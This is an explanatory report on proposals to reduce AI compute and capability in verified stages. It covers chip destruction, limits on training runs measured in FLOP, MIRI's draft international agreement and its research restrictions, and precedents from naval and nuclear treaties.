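# Reducing AI compute and capability in verified stages while research continues

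## What can be reduced, and how a reduction is measured

In a staged reduction of artificial intelligence (AI), a country or company lowers its capacity to build or run advanced AI systems in agreed steps, and other parties check each step before the next begins. The precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals to agreed numbers and let each other's inspectors count what remained. Proposals for AI would limit specialised chips, the computing jobs those chips do, or the abilities of finished systems, and most would let research continue at the lower level. No government or company is known to have accepted such an arrangement, so the proposals exist only as drafts, essays and scenarios.

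Earlier appeals asked for less than a reduction. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed a letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Nobody would have had to give up anything already built. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes the letter and reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

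### How compute, algorithms and data produce capability

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which use very large collections of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. A developer feeds the network a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. The passages are the data. The algorithms are the network's layout and the rule for adjusting its weights. Compute is the processing capacity used for the arithmetic. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests or do tasks, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

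Researchers disagree about how much compute, algorithms and data each contribute to AI progress. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, puts compute first, arguing that better algorithms and more data matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. One critic in the online discussion of that scenario expects researchers to publish a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. A cut in compute slows AI directly if Epoch is right, but helps only until somebody finds that algorithm if the critic is right.

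The AI Now Institute notes that "compute" can mean either the number of calculations a task takes or the hardware that performs them. Analysts measure the size of a task in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and the capacity of hardware in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, a unit based on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations per second a chip can theoretically perform by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion.

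Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that threshold would take 10,000 H100s about 15 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, the rate that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes. OpenAI's whole fleet, which Epoch puts at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, would in principle need two hours. Nobody trains a single model on a whole fleet, but the comparison illustrates how little a fleet's size has to do with the size of any one job.

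Final training runs took a small share of the compute budget for research and development at the three developers that Epoch AI compared (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai). Much of the rest went to experiments. Capability research compute is all the compute a developer uses to make more capable models. It covers those experiments, the training runs, and AI agents that do research inside the company. Some of this is technically inference, because a finished model is running when it writes practice material for its successor or when an agent tests a new training method. A rule that banned training but allowed all inference would therefore let part of capability research continue.

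### Effective compute

Two developers with the same chips can get very different results if one has better methods. Analysts combine the two factors in one identity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on a starting date, divided by the compute needed now, so it starts at 1. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer has 100 units of physical compute when an agreement begins, which gives it an effective compute of 100 × 1 = 100. It destroys half its chips, and effective compute falls to 50 × 1 = 50. If its researchers later find methods that reach the same performance with half the compute, efficiency rises to 2 and effective compute returns to 50 × 2 = 100. In the same way, a tenfold gain in efficiency cancels a 90 percent cut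 in physical compute.

Estimates vary on how fast efficiency rises. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that the two factors together give a gain of 12 to 15 times a year. A party that cut its chips by 90 percent once and then returned to that trend would regain its old position in under a year, so a cut has little lasting effect without some control over new chips.

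The identity is true by definition, but it can mislead readers into treating the two factors as independent. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which take compute, so cutting the first factor probably slows the growth of the second. Supporters and critics of chip cuts disagree about the size of this effect, and it is one of the main points on which they differ.

### Five things a party can lower

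| What the party lowers | Unit of the cut | What the cut leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Methods, finished models, and the use of the remaining chips |
| Largest permitted training run | Total FLOP per model | The chip stock, inference, and any number of smaller runs |
| Share of compute spent on capability research | Percentage of chip-hours | The size of the fleet |
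| Capability of the models in use | Score on an agreed test | Chips, know-how, and stronger models kept in storage |
| Efficiency of the methods in use | Extra compute needed for the same performance | The chip stock, and knowledge of the faster method |

Chips attract the most attention because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the reasons for focusing on chips: advanced AI requires them, large numbers of them are hard to hide, their owners can stop others from using them, inspectors can count them, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

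Counting chips can hide an increase in computing capacity. In Epoch's figures, one of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips equals 2.53 H100s. A party that scrapped 1,000 H100s and installed 500 GB200s could report that it had halved its chips and cut its power draw by 28 percent, even though its computing capacity had risen by 27 percent. A count in H100-equivalents would show that increase, but it measures only rated speed and ignores memory and the links between chips, which decide whether a group of chips can train a large model together. The "hardwired" pause that Nautilus describes would have factories switch to inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but be of no practical use for training new ones. A count in H100-equivalents alone would treat such a chip like any other of the same speed.

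The effect of a reduction also depends on whose chips the agreement covers. Cloud companies own almost all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so if either developer cut its compute, it might only be ending a lease, and the cloud company would then rent the same chips to another customer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the laboratories of Google and Meta used roughly another 15 percent. An agreement that bound only these five developers would leave out more than half of the world's AI compute.

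A limit on training runs is easier to write into law, since several statutes already use FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* quotes defenders of such limits, who say that training compute correlates with capability and risk, and that regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. The EU figure, though, triggers a legal presumption and does not prohibit training above it. A fixed limit also loosens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubles, a cap of 10^25 FLOP has to fall to 5 × 10^24 to keep the same model out of reach. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat the size of the initial training run as a proxy for risk that is only sometimes accurate. They expect that agreements may later have to cover inference and post-training, which is the further training a model gets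 after its initial run.

A smaller share of compute for capability research does not necessarily mean less research. A developer that cuts the share from 60 to 30 percent while doubling its fleet uses as much compute for that research as before. The unit of measurement, whether money, chip-hours or FLOP, also matters. Epoch notes that experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so the same budget buys fewer operations. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, uses the term "pacing" for a policy that encourages companies to shift resources away from capability research. It involves setting a threshold at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, and rewarding companies that have passed it when they move resources to safer work.

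Capability is what people actually worry about, and it is the hardest of the five to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set. A developer would have to retire an existing model only if the limit were higher than that model's perplexity. Even then, the developer would keep the chips and the knowledge to train it again.

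Giving up an efficient method lowers the second factor in the identity and leaves the first unchanged. The extra compute or lost performance is called the safety tax. For example, many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Suppose a model that reasoned in an unreadable form could match the performance of a readable one with two thirds of the compute (an invented figure). A developer that kept to readable reasoning would then need 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. The developer could switch to the more efficient method at any time, because it would still know how to use it.

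### Reduction, freeze, pause and slower growth

Public debate confuses fast growth, slower growth, a freeze and a reduction in compute. AI 2027 projected that the leading company's compute would multiply by 3.4 each year. At that rate, a company that starts with 100 units has 340 after twelve months. It might have 150 under slower growth, and it would still have 100 under a freeze. It would have fewer than 100 only under a reduction.

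A pause differs from a reduction because it stops an activity for a set time or until some condition holds, and the chip fleet may grow in the meantime. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 without giving up any hardware. The article stresses that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and the public could keep using the current ones. The hardwired plan is also a pause, of perhaps ten years, during which the number of inference chips would rise.

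One plan can combine slower growth with a pause. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. How a plan is classified also depends on what is measured, because effective compute keeps growing under a freeze on chips as long as algorithms improve.

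If a party switches off its surplus chips and stores them, they form an overhang, which is capacity that would allow a sudden jump in capability if the agreement ended. Destroying the chips prevents that overhang, but algorithms that researchers discover in the meantime can still create one.

### The steps of a verified stage

Scher and Thiergart define verification as any process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the party that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. In a mutual reduction, each side is both Prover and Verifier.

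A stage begins with a baseline declaration, in which the Prover states how many chips it holds, their type and location, and, if the cut concerns their use, what they are used for. Inspectors then visit, count the chips, and compare the count with other records. Scher and Thiergart would have the inspectors install cameras or similar monitoring, so that declared chips cannot be removed unnoticed. The Prover then makes the cut, for example from 1,000,000 H100-equivalents to 800,000, and the Verifier confirms the new total. If both sides have done what the stage requires, they proceed to the next one, and if not, they can stay at the last level that both confirmed.

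The declaration comes first because an error there carries through every later step. If the Prover holds 1,000,000 chips but declares 900,000, a verified cut of one half leaves it with 450,000 declared chips and 100,000 hidden ones, so the real cut is 45 percent. Chips outside the declared and monitored stock are called covert compute. Public estimates are too imprecise to replace a declaration. Epoch's 90 percent range for OpenAI alone runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

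The destruction of a chip has to be verified only once, but a promise about how chips are used has to be verified for as long as it lasts. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a forbidden job. The 10^25 FLOP run above takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, and a fleet of 800,000 H100s has 576 million in a month, so the register would have to account for more than 99 percent of them to rule out one such run.

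### Four designs and where they part

In the simplest design, each side destroys part of its chips, or replaces them with fewer, more efficient ones, when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on rules about use. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the FLOP used in training, track chips and ban dangerous research, while people kept the AI applications they already have. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would leave the chips in place and move compute and talent from risky automated research to applications, inference or safety. The last design keeps compute plentiful and gives up risky methods. *AI 2040* comes close to this, since it lets compute grow while governments hold back algorithmic progress. A commenter who had worked on that document for months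 prefers the reverse, "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of chips, slow algorithmic progress as a result, and gain perhaps 15 to 30 years. That disagreement rests on factual disputes about whether inspectors could confirm a cut in chips or in their use, how soon better algorithms would cancel it, how much useful research would survive it, and whether a rival government would sign and then keep its word.

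## First design: each side destroys or replaces part of its chips

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. He is responding to the common objection that neither country could check whether the other was keeping a deal to slow AI. He argues that inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has been destroyed, but would find it much harder to confirm that a working chip is not being used to build a better model. Greenblatt does not specify the capability level or the fraction, and the two governments would also have to agree on whose AI has to reach that level.

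He refers readers to a related post, "Cull the GPUs", by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2040*. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip most AI developers use.) The plan in *AI 2040* lets compute grow, so culling chips would be nearly the opposite.

### Why destroy chips instead of restricting their use

Greenblatt concedes that a comprehensive deal would probably be better if the parties carried it out well, because they could keep using their chips for safety research and ordinary business. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to work on superintelligence, has drafted such a deal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

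Such a deal is hard to check. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the operator of a running data centre could log what the chips do for auditors to review later. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the jobs on hardware that both sides trust, or infer the type of job from outward signs such as power draw. The operator may have good reason to resist, since the code and data behind a job are often secret. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, described work on such checks as early-stage research and said that the people doing it were not sure what to do. Destroying chips avoids the problem for those chips, since they can no longer run jobs that need inspection.

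Greenblatt assumes that each government has a good sense of how many chips the other country's developers control. He calls this doable but not trivial, and thinks intelligence agencies could probably come within 5 percent, though at least one critic doubts this. Both sides need to agree on the total number of chips before they can agree on what counts as half.

Countries could establish the total by gathering the chips before anybody destroys them. Article V of MIRI's draft agreement would bring nearly all AI chips into declared facilities, which MIRI notes would make them easier to destroy if necessary. Countries could gather the chips in stages. In MIRI's example, they would declare and centralise every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and every one with more than 10,000 in the next 30. MIRI admits that a slower schedule gives a dishonest government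 more time to hide chips.

### Equal percentages and equal ceilings

The word "fraction" in Greenblatt's proposal could mean very different bargains. Suppose side A has 10 million H100-equivalents and side B has 1.5 million. These numbers are illustrative, but the imbalance is roughly realistic. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, says the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1, compared with 6.7 to 1 in the example.

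The table compares percentage cuts with a ceiling of 1 million H100-equivalents for each side. Its figures are in millions of H100-equivalents. It includes a cut of 82.6 percent because that leaves the two sides with 2 million combined, the same total as under the ceiling.

| Rule | A gives up | B gives up | A keeps | B keeps | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 to 1 | 8.5 |
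| Both cut 50% | 5 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.75 | 6.7 to 1 | 4.25 |
| Both cut 82.6% | 8.26 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 0.26 | 6.7 to 1 | 1.48 |
| Equal ceiling of 1 million | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

An equal percentage cut preserves the ratio between the two sides' stocks and narrows the absolute gap. An equal ceiling leaves them with equal stocks, but A has to destroy 90 percent of its chips and B only a third, so A gives up 18 times as many H100-equivalents as B. MIRI puts the price of 16 H100s in mid-2025 at around $500,000, or about $31,000 each. At that price, A would destroy hardware that cost about $280 billion and B about $16 billion.

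B might still object to the percentage cut because it lengthens A's lead in time, even though it shrinks the gap in compute. Suppose developing a certain model takes 1 million H100-equivalents running for a year (again an invented figure), and only compute affects the speed. Before any cut, A needs 1.2 months and B needs 8, so A finishes about 7 months earlier. After both sides destroy half their chips, A needs 2.4 months and B needs 16, so A finishes almost 14 months earlier. Under the equal ceiling, both would need a year.

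Percentage cuts also reward a side for buying chips before the baseline declaration. If both sides expect to destroy half of the chips they declare, a side that buys an extra million beforehand ends up with half a million more. An equal ceiling doesn't create this incentive.

Lowering a ceiling in stages also means that A has to make cuts before B does. If the ceiling starts at 5 million H100-equivalents and falls to 2 million and then 1 million, A destroys 8 million in the first two stages while B destroys none. B could build new data centres during those stages, because it starts well below the limit. A would presumably insist that B freeze its stock in the meantime, or that the two sides accept unequal ceilings and lower them together. With a ratio of 2 to 1, for example, A might go down to 2 million and B to 1 million, which would leave A with a much smaller lead than it has now.

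### Naval and nuclear precedents

Governments have made both kinds of bargain over weapons. The notes to MIRI's *Article IV* cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States agreed to limit their navies. A table in the treaty names the ships to be scrapped. The treaty also set unequal ceilings, allowing Britain and the United States 5 tons each of battleships and other capital ships for every 3 tons allowed to Japan.

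MIRI also cites the first START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 and which took effect in 1994. It limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on a total of 1,600 missiles and bombers. An equal ceiling was easier to accept than it would be for chips, because the two arsenals were already similar in size.

Scher uses START as a model for AI. One country would announce that it was decommissioning a particular data centre, much as it once did with particular weapons, and the other country would check. Listing data centres would work better than listing chips. The naval negotiators could name every ship because there were only dozens, whereas side A in the example would have to account for millions of chips, each small enough to carry.

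The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 supports Greenblatt's preference for promises that outsiders can check. MIRI points out that the treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Its negotiators agreed on a limited ban they could verify and left the rest for later. A deal to destroy chips would likewise start with a step that can be verified and leave other limits on AI for later.

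The comparison with weapons has limits, several of which Scher lists himself. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies do most AI development, so a government might have to buy or seize the chips it had promised to destroy. Nearly everyone already fears nuclear and chemical weapons, while many people do not yet regard AI as dangerous. Scher also compares the money at stake with that in the Montreal Protocol, which banned CFCs, industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time, and NVIDIA's shares were worth $4 trillion when he spoke in August 2025. Comparing the size of a market with the value of a company exaggerates the difference, but AI is plainly the larger industry.

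One critic of Greenblatt's proposal objects that surplus warheads contribute nothing to the economy, while even a very old GPU can do useful civilian work. This objection is more about the economic loss from a reduction than about the method. Inspectors could watch a company shred its chips as easily as they watched an air force cut up its bombers, but the company and its customers would lose computing power they wanted to keep.

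Another difference, Scher argues, is that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill everyone, including its makers. A government that believed this would have a reason to give up chips whatever its rival did, though it would still want its rival to do the same.

*If you can't trust, then verify* bases the nuclear analogy on the idea that most of the risk from each technology depends on one scarce resource, which is fissile material for bombs and chips for AI. Tracking that resource is therefore a way to track most of the danger. But unlike a kilogram of plutonium, a chip becomes more powerful as algorithms improve, so a ceiling on chips would need to be revised more often than a ceiling on warheads.

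### Replacing old chips with fewer new ones

A party might be more willing to give up chips if it received better ones in return. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that it replaces 1 million old chips of 1 H100-equivalent each with 250,000 new ones of 2.5 each, and that a new chip draws 1.4 times as much power as an old one.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | −75% |
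| Power draw (one old chip = 1) | 1,000,000 | 350,000 | −65% |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 625,000 | −37.5% |

The party can truthfully announce that it has removed three quarters of its chips, although it has given up little more than a third of its capacity. Under a limit on the number of chips, a party that had to cut its count by 60 percent could install 400,000 new chips and keep its full capacity of 1 million H100-equivalents. A limit on power draw would work only slightly better. If the agreement halved the permitted draw, the party could run about 357,000 new chips with a combined capacity of 893,000 H100-equivalents, a real cut of 11 percent. Under either limit, each new generation of hardware would let the party keep more capacity.

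A limit in H100-equivalents closes them, because 625,000 H100-equivalents is the same amount of compute whichever chips supply it. MIRI's draft uses the same unit and covers any group of connected chips above 16 H100-equivalents. In the example, a party would exceed that threshold with 17 of the old chips or 7 of the new ones.

Scher says that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so the exchange in the table would save enough electricity for roughly 650,000 homes. It would also make undeclared data centres harder to find, because inspectors detect them partly by their power draw. A hidden site of a given capacity would need 44 percent less power with the new chips than with the old.

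The new chips could also have monitoring built in, which may be the best reason for the exchange. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security written mainly with export controls in mind, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from working unless the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence, which is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If a party refused an inspection, the regulator could decline to renew its licences and the chips would stop working. A sealed-off part of the chip could also report how much computation a training run had used, without revealing the data or letting the owner alter the report.

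Many chips already have some of these features. Google, for example, checks remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But manufacturers did not design the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, such as a government trying to cheat on a treaty. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to add adequate protection. As an intermediate step, it suggested making chips that tampering would permanently mark. That would be enough where inspectors visit occasionally, as they would under a staged reduction.

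MIRI is less optimistic about the timing. It considers two to five years the relevant estimate for chips that could resist a competent government with much to lose if caught. More than a year after that estimate appeared, MIRI knew of no significant progress. Manufacturers would then need more time to produce the chips. MIRI thinks engineers might instead add monitoring to existing chips within one or two years, if somebody was already tracking them. If this succeeded, a party would not need to replace its chips to have them monitored, and the main remaining argument for an exchange would be lower power use.

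Neither Greenblatt nor MIRI proposes trading old chips for a smaller number of new ones. MIRI comes closest, since it expects that securely monitored chips could one day make centralisation unnecessary, but it does not propose supplying them in exchange for old ones. An exchange would require chip factories to keep running, and some supporters of deep cuts want to close them.

### What the parties may do with the chips they keep

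Greenblatt's basic version puts no limits on the remaining chips. Their owners could train larger models, serve customers, study safety or run AI agents that do capability research. Inspectors would therefore have no reason to look at what the chips were doing, which makes the proposal easy to verify.

It also means that a moderate cut might not reduce capability research. If side A uses 3 million of its 10 million H100-equivalents for that research, only a cut of more than 70 percent would leave too few chips to continue it at the same scale. In practice, research would probably lose some chips, because a company that took them all from paying customers would lose revenue that funds its work. But a government that cared more about the race than about revenue could protect research and take the whole cut from other uses.

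New chips could also make up for the cut. At the growth rate that AI 2027 projected for the leading company, a party would recover from a 50 percent cut in about 7 months and from a 90 percent cut in less than 2 years. Scher thinks controls on production seem feasible, and speculatively estimates that about three factories in the world make the main processor in these chips.

Some people would go further and close the factories. The AI researcher David Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, objects to a documentary that presented government surveillance of everybody and uncontrolled access to dangerous AI as the only two choices. He would rather dismantle the supply chain. A participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* suggested that governments could destroy a large part of the existing GPUs, then the factories, then the lithography machines that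 print circuits onto silicon, and finally disperse the teams that know how to build them. Nobody could then resume the race quickly if the agreement broke down. Another participant preferred a gentler version in which governments would end production of advanced lithography machines, retire the remaining ones, and let the stock of chips shrink as old ones fail, perhaps also buying some chips back to destroy them.

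A member of the team behind *AI 2040* replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as their own plan or better, but worried about secret projects. In this section's example, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s equals 1 percent of side A's original 10 million, but 10 percent of what A would hold under a ceiling of 1 million. If both sides gave up all their declared chips, it would be the largest AI cluster in the world. The team member suggested that over ten years or so, such a project might also make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while everyone else made no progress. The team has modelled both AI progress and secret sites, and the member did not think it obvious which plan would work better.

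## Second design: lower the limits on training and restrict research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, would let the world keep most of its chips but would restrict how they are used. MIRI considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, because a country that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. But it thinks inspectors could track chips and check their use, so the extra time would not clearly justify destroying them.

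### The case for limiting training

MIRI would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so MIRI uses training compute as a proxy and sets the limit low. It wants the limit in place before anybody trains a dangerous model, because a finished model is harder to control. If a model could help people build weapons, governments would have to monitor what every copy was doing. A limit on training only requires them to distinguish training from inference, which is much easier.

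This argument has become harder to apply since MIRI made it in August 2025, when MIRI thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Developers now run AI agents that do research, so an agreement signed today might have to restrict some inference as well. MIRI wanted to avoid restricting inference because that would require more invasive checks.

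MIRI also argues from the size of the risk. It notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, while governments strictly regulate the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. People who doubt the extinction risk might still support a halt because they worry about mass unemployment, misuse or war. MIRI admits that the agreement would give up the benefits of better AI, end the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and cost industry money. Its best answer is that people would keep the AI systems they already have.

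### Declared sites and monitored chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. Each country would register its chips by type, location and serial number, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction.

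The limit of 16 applies to each cluster, not to a country's total. Two servers with eight H100s each could stay outside the monitored sites, but three in the same building could not. Chips in different buildings also count as one cluster if fast links join them or they work on the same job. A country could therefore have thousands of small, unmonitored clusters, and the agreement relies partly on monitoring chip sales to stop people from combining them.

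In an appendix, MIRI gives a faster schedule for gathering the chips in stages than in its other example. Governments would begin monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters could take two years, well beyond the agreement's 120 days. Large sites come first because they can quickly reach 10^24 FLOP, the most the agreement allows for a single training run. MIRI calculates that 100,000 H100s could do so in under three hours. Even on this schedule, a cluster of 9,000 H100s that went unmonitored until day 10 could have passed the limit in about 31 hours.

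At the declared sites, inspectors would continuously check what the chips were doing. The agency could also make forbidden uses physically difficult, for example by requiring owners to connect chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so the owners could run existing models but not train large new ones.

If the agency could not confirm what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The size of the cut in compute would therefore depend on how well monitoring worked. With reliable monitoring, nearly all chips could keep serving customers. But MIRI expects that until remote monitoring became secure, chips would need either constant monitoring on site or a shutdown. A country without enough inspectors might have to switch off many of its chips,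 which would create an overhang.

Military and intelligence data centres would have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors than other data centres. This exception would make the agreement easier for governments to sign, although MIRI acknowledges that some might consider it unfair. Chip factories could keep working if the agency could track what they made. The United States and China could also cap total production at a level that would let them replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses.

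### The limits on training

The agreement has separate limits for new models and for post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

| Total compute of the run | New model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10^22 and up to 10^23 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
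| Above 10^23 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

To get approval, a developer would have to give the agency the training code, access to the data, and an estimate of the training FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the agency could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

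These limits are far below the amount of compute that leading developers use now. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which is 500 times the threshold for the ban on new training. Even DeepSeek's V3, a much cheaper Chinese model, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also above the threshold. According to MIRI's summary, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Nobody would have to delete those models, so the best AI in use would stay about as capable as it was, while new models would probably be weaker.

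The lower limit on post-training deals with models that people already have. Developers have released the weights of many of these models. Governments could not realistically stop people from running them, but could stop anyone from using a large amount of compute to make them more capable.

How much could somebody do with the 16 chips that escape monitoring? An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If the cluster runs at 40 percent of its rated speed, it performs:

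16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

At that speed it takes about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. MIRI assumes the owner would use 8-bit numbers, which doubles the rated speed, and would keep the chips 50 percent busy. The agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so MIRI's more cautious assumptions are probably the better ones to use.

| Total compute | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
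|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (limit for new models) | 5 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 2,500 years | 1,000 years |

The 16-chip rule works well against secret training of new models, since few people would wait two years for a model weaker than ones they can download. It works less well against post-training, because someone with an open model could break the post-training limit in a few months on unmonitored hardware, provided the model fit in the chips' memory.

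One critic in the online discussion of the agreement thought the 16-chip threshold too strict, because 16 chips would need centuries to match the largest current training runs. The critic proposed 64, which would need about 50 years even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. One of the drafters replied that the relevant comparison was 10^24 FLOP, which 16 chips can reach far sooner. MIRI has considered lowering the threshold to 8 but expects small clusters to be hard to find.

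### Which research stops

The agreement would restrict research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the compute needed to train it. It would also restrict research on methods for spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips or ways to make them. The agency would sort this research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that must stop. The ban on the second group would also cover funding, teaching and publishing it.

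The rule on chips conflicts with the idea of exchanging old chips for fewer, more efficient ones, because such an exchange would have to rely mostly on chips already designed when the agreement began. MIRI also considers the more efficient chips easier to hide.

People could keep using existing AI services, and developers could build narrow systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling. The agency could let some of these projects exceed the training limits if it judged them safe. Safety researchers could study existing models and retrain them within the post-training limit. But much safety work might be hard to classify. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may also make it more capable. One of the drafters conceded in the online discussion that they did not yet have good answers on the details of the research rules.

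MIRI calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but believes that limits on compute would fail without them. Citing past trends, MIRI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match Grok 4 within the limit after about six years, using only 10^24 FLOP. After about ten years it would take 10^22 FLOP, which 16 unmonitored H100s could provide in 18 days. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which MIRI considers perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable.

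Progress can also come in jumps. According to an estimate that MIRI cites, the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A government could adjust the limits to match a steady trend, but it might get no warning of another such discovery. MIRI also worries that approaches to AI unlike today's neural networks might need so little compute that they would stay below any limit on training.

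These arguments give a good reason to restrict some research, though the calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate after researchers could no longer run most of their large experiments. The restrictions would be harder to enforce than the limits on chips, and inspectors would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. MIRI cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it. American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

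### How governments would change the limits

The agency's head, the Director-General, could propose new limits, but the United States and China would each have a veto. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. To find out whether the limits needed changing, the agency would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and see what a given amount of compute could now produce.

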